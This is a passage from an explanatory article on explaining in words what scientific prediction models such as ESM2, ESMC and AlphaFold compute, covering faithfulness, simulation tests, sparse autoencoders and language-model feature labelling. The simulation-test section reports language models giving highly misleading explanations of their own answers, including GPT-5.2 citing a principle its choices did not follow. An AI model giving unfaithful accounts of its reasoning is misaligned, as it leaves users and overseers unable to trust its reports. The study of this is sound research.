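# Explaining in Natural Language What Scientific Prediction Models Compute

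## What does it mean to explain a scientific model's computation in words?

A scientific prediction model is a neural network that learns from scientific data, such as protein sequences, DNA or measurements of cells, to predict a scientific quantity. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, Evo 2 predicts DNA letter by letter, and the ESM models can estimate how well a protein will tolerate a mutation. These models turn input into predictions through a great deal of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nobody can interpret those numbers directly. Explaining such a model in natural language means describing this arithmetic correctly, at a useful level of detail.

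Researchers want such sentences for different reasons. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, a survey of explanation methods, argue that opacity undermines trust in predictions and raises concerns about safe use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that users need a basis for deciding when to rely on an output, and that explanations can expose errors. For example, Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, note that examining a model's internals can reveal whether it relies on genuine biology or on a shortcut in its data. The most ambitious hope is to learn science from the model. Hunklinger and Ferruz call this the "Teacher" role, in which an explanation would reveal general biological rules that nobody had yet written down, and they found no existing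 method that does this.

### The models and their parts

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are twenty standard kinds, each with its own letter, so a protein's sequence can be written as a string of letters. The chain folds, and much of what a protein does depends on its folded shape. Many proteins bind a zinc ion. One common binding site consists of two cysteines and two histidines, which folding brings together around the ion. A small protein domain with this kind of site is called a zinc finger. As an example, we use a hypothetical "zinc model" that takes an amino-acid sequence and outputs the probability that the protein binds zinc.

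Such a model can start from a protein language model, a network that learns to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences and does not read or write human language. Cai and colleagues describe how one of these, ESM2, is trained. The procedure hides a few amino acids in each of millions of sequences, the network predicts them from the rest of the sequence, and each error leads to a small adjustment to the network. Nobody gives the network information about zinc at this stage. A developer can then train it further on a smaller set of proteins whose zinc binding is known. A structure predictor, such as AlphaFold, instead outputs the three-dimensional shape of a protein or complex. A genome model, such as Evo 2, works on DNA letters rather than amino acids.

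All of these networks compute in steps, called layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and a whole vector of them is a representation. ESM2 produces one vector for every amino acid, typically hundreds to thousands of numbers long, so a protein of 300 amino acids can give hundreds of thousands of numbers at one layer. No single number stands for a property such as electric charge or contact with a metal, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that respond to some kinds of input and not to others. A label is a short description in words of what makes a feature active, such as "cysteines that hold zinc". Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work uses sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned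 dictionary.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a known property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from a middle layer's activations which cysteines touch a metal, that layer contains the information. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation or an input and observing the output. Ablating a part of the model means removing it, and steering a feature means increasing or decreasing its activation.

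Hunklinger and Ferruz sort the existing methods into four groups by where the researcher looks. The first group estimates which proteins in the training data most influenced a prediction, and the second scores how much each amino acid in the input contributed to it. The third examines components of the model, such as neurons, features or attention scores (the weights by which a network relates one position in a sequence to another). The fourth alters the sequence systematically and records how the prediction changes at the output. Nearly all of these methods produce scores and maps, which a person or a language model must then put into sentences, and that step can introduce errors even when every score is right.

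### One sentence, three subjects

The sentence "This site binds zinc because of two cysteines and two histidines" can be a claim about the molecule, the model's output, or the model's computation. A laboratory can test the claim about the molecule by replacing one of the four amino acids and measuring whether the zinc still binds. As a claim about the output, the sentence means that the high probability the model gives for zinc binding depends on the four letters representing those amino acids, and would drop if one of them changed. As a claim about the computation, it means that somewhere in its layers the network detects the four amino acids in the right arrangement, and that this detection raises the probability.

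The chemistry can be true while both statements about the model are false. Suppose the zinc model has learned only to recognise a protein family, a group of proteins with a common ancestor and similar sequences. Nearly every protein in this family binds zinc, so the model is nearly always right about its members. The four residues explain why the protein binds zinc, but the model does not use them to make its prediction.

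Cai and colleagues warn that when test proteins have close relatives in the training set, a high score may reflect recall rather than learned rules. Gordon and colleagues, as summarised by Hunklinger and Ferruz, traced the predictions of protein language models back to their training sequences and found that evolutionary relatives of the protein in question had the most influence. Protein family is therefore the first alternative explanation to rule out, though this finding does not prove that any particular model relies on it.

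A model's output also may not show what the model computes. A model that recognises the family might well lower its probability when a cysteine is removed, because the altered sequence resembles the family a little less. The output would then depend on the cysteine even though nothing inside the model represents a metal site.

The opposite inference, from a good explanation of the model to a fact about nature, can also fail. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish the natural phenomenon, the model that approximates it and the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers check the model's reliability by comparing it with the phenomenon's outcomes, and check the explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism by which nature produces the outcomes, so even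 a perfect match in both would not show that the model works as nature works. The explanation can supply a candidate hypothesis about nature, provided that prior theory, evidence from comparable systems or an experiment supports it.

Oh and Jin accept that a model's reliability gives good reason to believe its predictions, but deny that it gives good reason to believe claims about mechanisms. The zinc model supports their view, because it can be almost perfectly reliable on natural proteins even though the true description of it, "recognises the family", contains no chemistry. Their argument is somewhat weaker when a model has been tested on a wider range of inputs. A model that was right about every conceivable mutant would have to depend on the four residues somehow. But someone would have to make and measure the mutants to know that the model was right, and those measurements would already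 be the outside evidence that Oh and Jin ask for.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. It can be either one without the other. The paper's example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to produce similar text for another model's decisions. This training rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. In biology, a language model trained on the biochemistry literature can produce the sentence about cysteines and histidines for any zinc finger, regardless of what the network being explained computed.

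Two of their rules for evaluation have uncomfortable consequences here. Human judgement must not decide whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could judge that would already understand the model. Nor may human-provided correct answers decide it, since these bring in what the model *should* have done, and a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one. Yet the commonest practice in protein research is to compare what an explanation method highlights with known biology. Hunklinger and Ferruz call this the "Evaluator" role, and of the five roles they distinguish it is the only one in wide use. (Besides the Teacher, the others are the Multitasker, which annotates new data, the Engineer, which makes the model more efficient, and the Coach, which changes its output.)

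Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, an explanation's agreement with a database of zinc sites is evidence of its plausibility. Oh and Jin reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, that the comparison confirms an explanation only if we assume the model already tracks the biology. The comparison is still useful because it can show that the model holds the relevant information. But no database records how a model reached its decision, so an explanation of that process can't be checked directly against one.

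Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misstated what the model relied on.

Any explanation shorter than the computation drops information, so it will diverge from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and call for judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness instead. A related measure is coverage, the share of a model's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. For example, a label can describe one feature correctly but leave out thousands of others that contribute to the same prediction.

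Describing a computation in words also loses precision. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined a set of machine-written neuron labels and found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of them. A label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Similarly, the protein label "metal-binding residues, particularly cysteines" would leave it unclear whether the feature should respond to a histidine. Huang and colleagues suspect that a programming language might be a better medium. That would remove the vagueness, but it would lose the readers for whom the explanations were meant to be in words.

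### Testing an explanation

If experts cannot confirm by reading that an explanation is faithful to the model's computation, researchers have to test it with experiments on the model. Three common tests check whether the explanation predicts when a part of the model is active, whether it helps an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs, and whether changing the named part has the effect the explanation implies.

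Huang and colleagues applied the activity test to labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They treated each label as a prediction about which strings activate the neuron. Precision is the share of strings fitting the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating strings that fit the label. They tested 300 neurons, drawn from those whose labels had scored best in the original work, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

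Labels with top scores could do so badly because the original score rested on ten text samples per neuron, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". The string "2001" is rare and will hardly ever appear in five random samples, so the label can score perfectly while being wrong about half of what it covers. A label such as "zinc-binding cysteines" could pass in the same way if the feature responds only to the cysteines of one large protein family and the sample contains no others. Those models are old, and the numbers should not be taken to represent current labelling methods, but the sampling problem remains.

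The simulation test concerns outputs. As *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes it, an observer studies one input with the model's answer and an explanation, and then infers what the model would output on other inputs. A good explanation should be general, so that it reveals something about unseen inputs, and precise, so that the inferences match what the model does. A high hit rate alone proves little, however, because the observer might have guessed as well unaided. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the observer therefore predicts twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take the difference, and also divide it by the largest improvement that was possible:

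simulation gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalised gain = simulation gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

A normalised gain of 1 means the explanation makes the model fully predictable, 0 means it does not help, and a negative value means it misleads.

In the same test of the zinc model that recognises a family, the observer sees one family member, for which the model outputs "binds", and must predict the output for ten other proteins, all invented. Without an explanation, the observer repeats "binds" for all ten. Given the plausible explanation ("two cysteines and two histidines"), the observer checks whether each protein has those four residues, and given the faithful one ("resembles the family"), whether it resembles the family.

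| Proteins | Zinc binding in the laboratory | Model's output | Without explanation | With "four residues" | With "family" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 family members, site intact | yes | binds | right | right | right |
| 3 family members, one cysteine replaced | no | binds | right | wrong | right |
| 2 unrelated proteins with the same site | yes | does not bind | wrong | wrong | right |
| 1 unrelated protein without the site | no | does not bind | wrong | right | right |
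| Correct predictions of the model | | | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The plausible explanation has a gain of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 (−0.67 after normalisation), while the faithful one has a gain of 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 (1 after normalisation). A biochemist who read both would probably prefer the plausible one, and would be right about the zinc in all ten cases.

The result depends on which proteins are in the test. If the ten were replaced by seven natural family members with intact sites and three unrelated proteins without the site, both explanations would predict the model's output perfectly, with the same gain of 0.3. Family membership and the site occur together in nature, so only the mutants and the unrelated binders distinguish the two explanations. Mayne and colleagues recommend drawing the changed inputs from real data, because artificial edits often produce incoherent cases. For proteins,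 following this advice leaves out many of the most informative cases, because evolution has already removed them.

Mayne and colleagues tested how well 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, explain their own answers. They used 7,000 pairs of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models acted as observers and predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 percent. Mayne and colleagues call between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one such case, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not intervening to justify letting a car hit four men, but chose to swerve when the sexes of the two groups were swapped.

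Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from levels of 30 to 36 percent. They take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. For scientific prediction models, the small size of the drop matters more, because AlphaFold and ESM2 write no sentences and an outsider always has to write the explanation. Here, explanations by outsiders with no access to the model's internals achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. Good general knowledge of a task seems to be enough to predict much of the behaviour of a model that does the task well. A positive simulation gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the model's computation.

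Intervening on a model's neurons comes closer to testing what the model computes. Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". A researcher runs the prompt through the model while setting the neurons labelled as year neurons to the values they take when the prompt contains 2000. If those neurons carry the year that the model uses, the output should become 2001. The tasks they ran on GPT-2 XL included converting units, putting a verb into the right tense and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, changing neurons selected by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as changing neurons picked at random, with a partial exception for numbers. Neurons selected because their measured activity followed the concept did far better, but only when hundreds were changed together, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

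Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to whole explanations in *NeuroFaith*. They extract the concepts that an explanation names, check the model's internals for each one, and report the share that passes. For example, a model asked for the home country of the director of the film *Persona* should first identify Ingmar Bergman, then answer Sweden. When Gemma-2-27B, a mid-sized language model, answered questions of this form correctly, the intermediate name in its explanation appeared in its decoded activations 69 percent of the time. For the smallest Gemma-2 model, the figure was 48 percent. Like a probe, this test shows that the name was present but not that it influenced the answer. Bhan and colleagues measure influence on the answer in a separate classification task, which gives stronger evidence.

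An explanation of the zinc model could fail in this way. A probe may find the metal site in the model's middle layers because the underlying protein language model learned to represent such sites before anyone trained it on zinc. If a researcher ablates the feature labelled "cysteines that hold zinc" and the probability stays at 0.95, the label may correctly describe the feature, but it does not explain the prediction.

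## How can a language model label the parts inside a scientific model?

To label a feature, for example as "cysteines that hold zinc", someone has to look at the proteins that activate it and work out what they share. Biologists have usually done this. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of how well small antibody fragments withstand heat, still relied heavily on expert analysis by hand. But one layer of a small protein language model can yield ten thousand features, far more than a laboratory is likely to examine, so several groups have a language model write the labels. They give it a list of proteins that activate each feature, along with database records about those proteins.

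A researcher runs many proteins through the scientific model and records the activations, then usually decomposes them into features with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, the researcher collects proteins that activate it and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. Finally, the researcher scores the description on proteins that the language model was not given when writing it.

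### From activations to features

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this procedure to each of the six layers of a small ESM-2 model, which represents every amino acid by 320 numbers per layer. They trained their autoencoders on these numbers from five million protein sequences. Each of the 320 positions is a neuron. A language model could in principle label the neurons directly, but single neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. The suspected reason is superposition, in which a network with more patterns to represent than neurons spreads each pattern over many neurons and uses each neuron for many patterns.

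A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W(x − b))

Here x is the list of activations at one amino acid, W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In InterPLM, f has 10,240 entries, 32 for each neuron. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

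x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, a list of 320 numbers that stays fixed after training. At a cysteine that holds zinc, the sum might consist of 0.9 times a "zinc site" direction, 0.4 times a "start of a helix" direction and a few smaller terms. Training adjusts the matrix, the offset and the directions to make the following loss small:

loss = mean of (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

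The mean of squares is the reconstruction error. The sum of strengths is a penalty for active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active at each amino acid but makes the reconstruction worse.

The autoencoder's training loss includes no biological information and doesn't guarantee that a direction corresponds to one concept or to one step in the model's computation. Researchers hope that sparse features will be interpretable. Simon and Zou could directly check how much the reconstruction loses by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much worse it predicted hidden amino acids. Relative to setting the whole layer to zero, the reconstructions preserved between 98.4 and 100 percent of the performance, depending on the layer. Erasing a layer is an extreme comparison, so a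 score near 100 percent doesn't mean the reconstruction is nearly perfect, and a small remaining error can still matter for a particular protein.

The largest published set of labelled features belongs to ESMC, a newer family of protein language models. Biohub, an institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released it in May 2026, as reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). To control sparsity, its autoencoders keep only the k strongest features at each amino acid and set the others to zero, instead of using a penalty. The autoencoder that Biohub studied most takes its input from layer 60 of the largest ESMC model and keeps 64 of 16,384 features.

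The size of the dictionary affects which features there are to label. Biohub's model card *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of metal binding. A small dictionary may have a single feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biohub offers dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features for the same layer. Unlike neurons, which are part of the scientific model itself, features depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so two accurate lists of labels for the same layer could look quite different.

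*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral and colleagues, 2025) applies both autoencoders and a variant called a transcoder to representations of single amino acids and whole proteins. A transcoder takes the input to a component of the network and learns to reproduce the component's output, using only a few active features at a time, like an autoencoder. Its features therefore represent a step of the computation rather than a stored state. MIT News describes such a decomposition as expanding 480 neurons into about 20,000 features. Other groups have applied autoencoders to structure prediction, as in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which covers the language model underneath ESMFold.

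In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) labelled every neuron in three ESM-2 models of different sizes instead of training an autoencoder. They argue that training one adds instability and makes the result depend on its random starting point. Their method avoids the autoencoder's arbitrary dictionary of features, but it has to label neurons that respond to several things at once.

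### Writing the description

A language model cannot read 50,000 proteins for each feature, so someone has to choose a sample. The sample should include more than the proteins that activate the feature most strongly, because those alone don't show where the response fades or stops. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, about 40 proteins per feature. Ten did not activate the feature, about ten activated it almost maximally, and the rest were spread over the range in between. For each protein, Claude received the feature's maximum activation, the positions and identities of the active amino acids, and the protein's entry in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. The entry included the protein's name, family, known function and binding sites.

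Claude used this table to write a detailed description and a one-sentence summary. According to its description of feature 9047, for example, the feature activates most strongly in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, at glycines, alanines or prolines between roughly positions 280 and 450. It activates moderately in other enzymes with similar binding patterns, and not at all in proteins that bind neither sugars nor nucleotides. This description is much more detailed than a three-word label, and most of it can be tested.

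Banerjee and colleagues recorded how strongly each of 500,000 whole protein sequences activated each neuron. For each neuron, they gave the sequences that activated it most to GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap language model, along with database annotations and computed properties such as electric charge and average water-avoidance (the GRAVY score). They asked for one sentence about stable properties that the proteins share, and sampled several candidates per neuron. GPT-4.1-nano labeled one neuron "Strongly activates for flagellin proteins involved in bacterial flagellum structure" and described another as responding to proteins with tryptophan synthase activity and negative GRAVY scores.

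To label ESMC's features, Biohub used a group of GPT-5 agents, language models that work through a task in several steps. According to Yoo's slides summarizing the ESMC preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, the agents repeatedly propose a hypothesis about a feature from its top Swiss-Prot proteins and then check it on other parts of the data. For each feature, they produce a summary of the concept, example proteins and a description of the activation pattern.

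### Scoring a label against annotated residues

The simplest way to check a label doesn't require a language model. For example, Swiss-Prot records which amino acids in a protein belong to a zinc finger, so a researcher can compare those positions with the positions where a feature is active. Researchers usually score the overlap with F1, which combines precision and recall.

Suppose that a test set contains five zinc fingers of 25 amino acids each, 125 annotated amino acids in all. An invented feature is active at ten positions: two cysteines in each of four zinc fingers, and two positions elsewhere. Eight of its ten activations lie inside a zinc finger, so its precision is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. It covers only 8 of the 125 annotated amino acids, so its recall is 0.064. The two combine as

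F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which gives 0.12. This is a harsh score for a feature that picks out four of the five zinc fingers. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain (a domain being a distinct unit of a protein, such as one zinc finger). A domain counts as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. Recall then becomes 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and F1 rises to 0.8.

One real feature is active at only two conserved positions in a kind of DNA-cutting domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It made no false detections on the 45 test examples, and its ordinary recall was 0.011, while its recall by domain was 1.0. Scoring recall by domain is a reasonable correction, but the score then doesn't reflect which part of the domain the feature detects. A feature for one particular cysteine and a feature for the entire zinc finger can both get a perfect score under the label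 "zinc finger".

Simon and Zou compared every feature with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. With thousands of features and hundreds of concepts, some pairs will match by chance, so they counted a match only if F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the original neurons per layer passed, covering 15 concepts.

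The raw counts overstate the autoencoder's advantage because it supplies 32 times as many candidates. The shares are 14 percent of neurons (46 of 320) and 25 percent of features (2,548 of 10,240). The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is more convincing, although a larger pool also gives each concept more chances of a good match.

At the level of whole proteins, Gujral and colleagues found many features tightly associated with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and their products do. The terms range from very broad to very specific.

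Some of the errors in these scores come from gaps in the database. In the invented example, the two stray activations might lie in a sixth zinc finger that no curator has recorded. The feature's precision would then be 1 and its recall 5 ÷ 6, for an F1 of 0.91. Simon and Zou found real cases of missing annotations. One feature marks a single conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short stretch found in a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot listed the Nudix box for all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature, and InterPro, another database, listed it for the remaining one. Simon and Zou recovered a missing annotation for a protein-cutting domain in the same way.

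Both of those facts had already been recorded elsewhere. A third proposal is based on feature 9047, which is active next to known binding sites in one bacterial glycosyltransferase. Simon and Zou suggest that related enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule and magnesium at the corresponding places, but they say this would need further validation.

### Scoring a description by simulated activations

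Swiss-Prot concepts fit fewer than 20 percent of InterPLM's features across layers, so descriptions of the other features need another test. A language model receives a feature's description and some new proteins, and predicts how strongly each protein will activate the feature. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured activations, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation.

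The table shows six invented proteins for a feature labelled "zinc-binding cysteines".

| Protein | Measured activation | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc finger protein A | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Zinc finger protein B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Iron–sulphur protein | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Enzyme with one cysteine at its zinc | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Collagen | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both columns have a mean of 0.4. To obtain the correlation, one subtracts the mean from every value, multiplies the two results for each protein and adds up the products, which gives 0.72. One then divides by the square root of the two columns' summed squares, 1.04 × 0.92:

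r = 0.72 ÷ √(1.04 × 0.92) ≈ 0.74

The label scores 0.74 although it misses one of the three proteins that activate the feature and wrongly includes one that does not. A better label might be "groups of cysteines that hold a metal". Simon and Zou report a similar median correlation, 0.72, over 1,200 randomly selected features, so the typical description is informative about its feature but may still contain mistakes of this size.

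Their test has a few other limits. Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, so the test did not score the parts of a description that concern position. They excluded features if they could not find 20 proteins with strong activations, and rare features are probably the hardest to describe. They also report no score for mismatched descriptions, which would show how much of the correlation a vague or wrong description could produce. However, a current language model might well write better descriptions from the same table than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

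Across the tested features, a feature's F1 was only weakly correlated (0.11) with the accuracy of its description. One feature matches the barrel-shaped part of certain bacterial transport proteins almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998, but the accuracy of its description, also measured as a correlation, was 0.73. Simon and Zou take the weak relation as a sign that Claude can describe features that fit no Swiss-Prot concept. They may be right, but the scores also measure different things, since F1 depends on where a feature is on or off and description accuracy is based on how strongly a whole protein activates it.

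Banerjee and colleagues use simulated activations to choose between labels. They trained Longformer, a language model built for long inputs, to predict a neuron's activation, on a scale of 0 to 10, using a candidate label, a protein's sequence and its annotations. For each neuron, they kept the label whose predictions correlated best with the true activations on held-out sequences. That label may still be poor if all the candidates were. Its score is also somewhat inflated because they used the same sequences to select the label and to score it. If several candidates were equally good, the one that happened to score highest on those sequences would be chosen.

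The ESMC descriptions are harder to judge. The hypothesis-and-verification cycle is sensible and should remove descriptions that fit only the proteins the agents started from. But Biohub's model card, its code repository (*A world model of protein biology*) and Yoo's slides give no accuracy figure for the finished descriptions. In an interview (Benchling's *Behind the Model*), Biohub's Sal Candido says that agents can make pretty good guesses about an uncharacterised protein's function from the descriptions of its active features, and adds that the paper does not go into this. This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether the individual descriptions are right, because an agent that reads five slightly wrong descriptions of kinase features will still guess that the protein is a kinase.

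*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports descriptions for all 16,384 features across 14 categories, including 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,984 for ligand-binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic function. A language model will write a description for any list of proteins, even a random one, so having a description is no evidence that a feature has a clear meaning. Complete coverage therefore doesn't by itself show progress over InterPLM, where most features match no concept.

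### Would an untrained model earn the same labels?

If a researcher can find meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing, their labels must come from the data or from the labelling method. Simon and Zou tested this by shuffling the numbers inside ESM-2's layers, which destroys what the model learned but keeps its size and shape. They then trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model and repeated the comparison with Swiss-Prot. None of the new features matched a biological concept, though hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid.

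The absence of concept matches in the shuffled model is strong evidence that the matches in the real model depend on training. Simon and Zou applied this control to database concepts but not to Claude's descriptions, and the single-amino-acid features are a reason to be cautious about those descriptions. If a shuffled model had a feature that responds to cysteine, the proteins that activate it most would probably include many zinc fingers and many small toxins held together by pairs of cysteines. A language model could describe these proteins in impressive biochemical detail, and the description might even predict some activations on new proteins, but readers couldn't tell from it that the network had learned nothing.

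*RumiFold* (2026) studies a language model trained to fold proteins. As a baseline, it keeps the model unchanged and replaces the trained autoencoder with an untrained one of the same size. A feature receives a database label only if it predicts the concept on held-out proteins better than the untrained autoencoder does. In the version trained on protein functions, 13.7 percent of features received a label, compared with 1.1 percent for the untrained autoencoder. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain and are active at only a few amino acids in each member. The zinc model's problem can therefore recur in a single feature, because a feature that detects one protein family may be active at exactly the cysteines that hold zinc.

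To compare ESMC's features with much simpler descriptions of a sequence, Hu and colleagues trained a basic classifier to assign bacterial and archaeal enzymes to 161 reaction types from the features active in each enzyme. It classified 78.9 percent of 974 test enzymes correctly. The same kind of classifier reached 57.3 percent when given only the three-letter fragments in each sequence, so the features contain considerably more information than local letter statistics.

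The comparison with BLASTp is closer. BLASTp is a standard tool that searches for related sequences, whose known function a researcher can assign to the new protein. It was right for 80.5 percent of the enzymes and found no relative for 123 of them. If those 123 count as errors, BLASTp was right about 92 percent of the time when it found a relative. The classifier using the features did better than BLASTp overall, at 85.6 percent, only when it also received the strength of each feature. The features are most useful for the 123 enzymes without a detectable relative, where the classifier's first five guesses included the correct type 62.1 percent of the time.

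However, these percentages don't test the descriptions, because the classifier received only numbers and would have scored the same if GPT-5 had written nonsense for every feature. Hu and colleagues looked at the descriptions afterwards, for the features that best distinguish each broad class of enzyme. For hydrolases, which break bonds with the help of water, the top feature's description is "nucleophilic elbow / catalytic triad geometry characteristic of α/β-hydrolase fold enzymes", which a biochemist would find very apt.

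But the feature's mutual information with the class, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is only 0.025. In the paper's data, the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase is about 0.77 bits (0.53 nats), so in either unit the feature removes at most 5 percent of it. The description may be correct, but the feature cannot be the main reason the classifier recognises hydrolases.

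### The labeller's vocabulary

In all four labelling projects, the language model works largely from what databases record about the proteins. The stated aim in Biohub's repository is for the agents to map features onto known biology. If a feature responds to something that no database records, the language model will tend to describe the most closely related thing that is recorded. For example, if a feature responds to a particular bend in the protein chain, and most of the sampled proteins with this bend are kinases, the language model will probably describe the feature as "kinases". This description will score well on new proteins as long as they come from the same database, where proteins with the bend are mostly kinases.

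In InterPLM, for example, feature 8386 detects a spiral structure that Swiss-Prot does not annotate and that occurs in proteins with many different functions. Claude identified the structure, but its description predicted the feature's activations less well than its descriptions of features tied to one kind of protein. Simon and Zou suggest that the diversity of the proteins made the prediction harder. When a pattern occurs in many protein families, the names and functions in the database entries no longer help to predict which proteins contain it.

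Annotating features with geometric properties of proteins might help. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) does this using the same small ESM-2 model as InterPLM and an autoencoder of the same size. Geometric properties can be computed for any protein with a known or predicted structure, whether or not a curator has studied its family. They would suit the bend in the chain but would be less useful for a feature that responds to where in the cell a protein works.

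The method's dependence on annotations also affects how easily it can move to other sciences, although the autoencoder's arithmetic would stay the same. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) cites a study that reports interpretable autoencoder features in models of single cells. These models take genes as input, and genes have names and recorded functions that a language model could use to label the features. A weather model's input is a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds, so a researcher would first have to attach text to each input, such as reports of the storms that occurred on that date. For a materials model, the text might be a crystal's recorded structure and properties.

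### Features that respond to several things

A single label suits a feature with a single meaning. Autoencoders are supposed to produce such features, but do not always do so. Claude's summary of one InterPLM feature mentions conserved leucines and cysteines "in leucine-rich repeat domains and metal-binding structural motifs", which are two quite different things. The feature may respond to both, or to one pattern that they share and that Claude did not recognise.

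Another InterPLM feature makes the second possibility plausible. Claude's summary connects it with glycines in collagen and in motifs that bind GTP, a molecule that cells use for energy and signalling. Simon and Zou examined where the feature is active along the chain and characterised it by its spacing, a glycine at every third position. Collagen is the classic protein with this repeat. Claude's summary had a correlation of 0.76 even though it described where the glycines occur instead of how they are spaced.

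The problem is more serious with neurons. Banerjee and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-nano to report only properties that stay stable across a neuron's top proteins. If a neuron responds to both flagellins and certain kinases, its top proteins will share hardly anything except some general property, such as a low GRAVY score. Several of the published labels mention general properties like this. These labels may be accurate, since a neuron in an early layer could well track charge or water-avoidance, but they don't distinguish such a neuron from one that responds to several unrelated kinds of protein. Banerjee and colleagues also conclude from the labels that early layers capture local chemistry and later layers capture function. This conclusion deserves the same caution because it rests on keyword searches through the labels.

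Weak responses can be as informative as strong ones. In InterPLM, three features match the Swiss-Prot concept for the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a group of bacterial transport proteins. Only one is specific to these receptors. The other two respond to barrel-shaped proteins more generally but still pass the threshold, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611. All three have the same database label, although "barrel" would describe the two general ones better. A researcher who examined only the proteins that activate each feature most strongly could easily miss the difference, which is a reason to prefer Simon and Zou's spread of weak, medium and strong examples to a sample of the strongest.

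### When a part is active and what it does

A correct label describes when a feature is active but not how later layers use it, as in the earlier example of the ablated zinc feature. Two features can be active on the same amino acid but affect the output differently.

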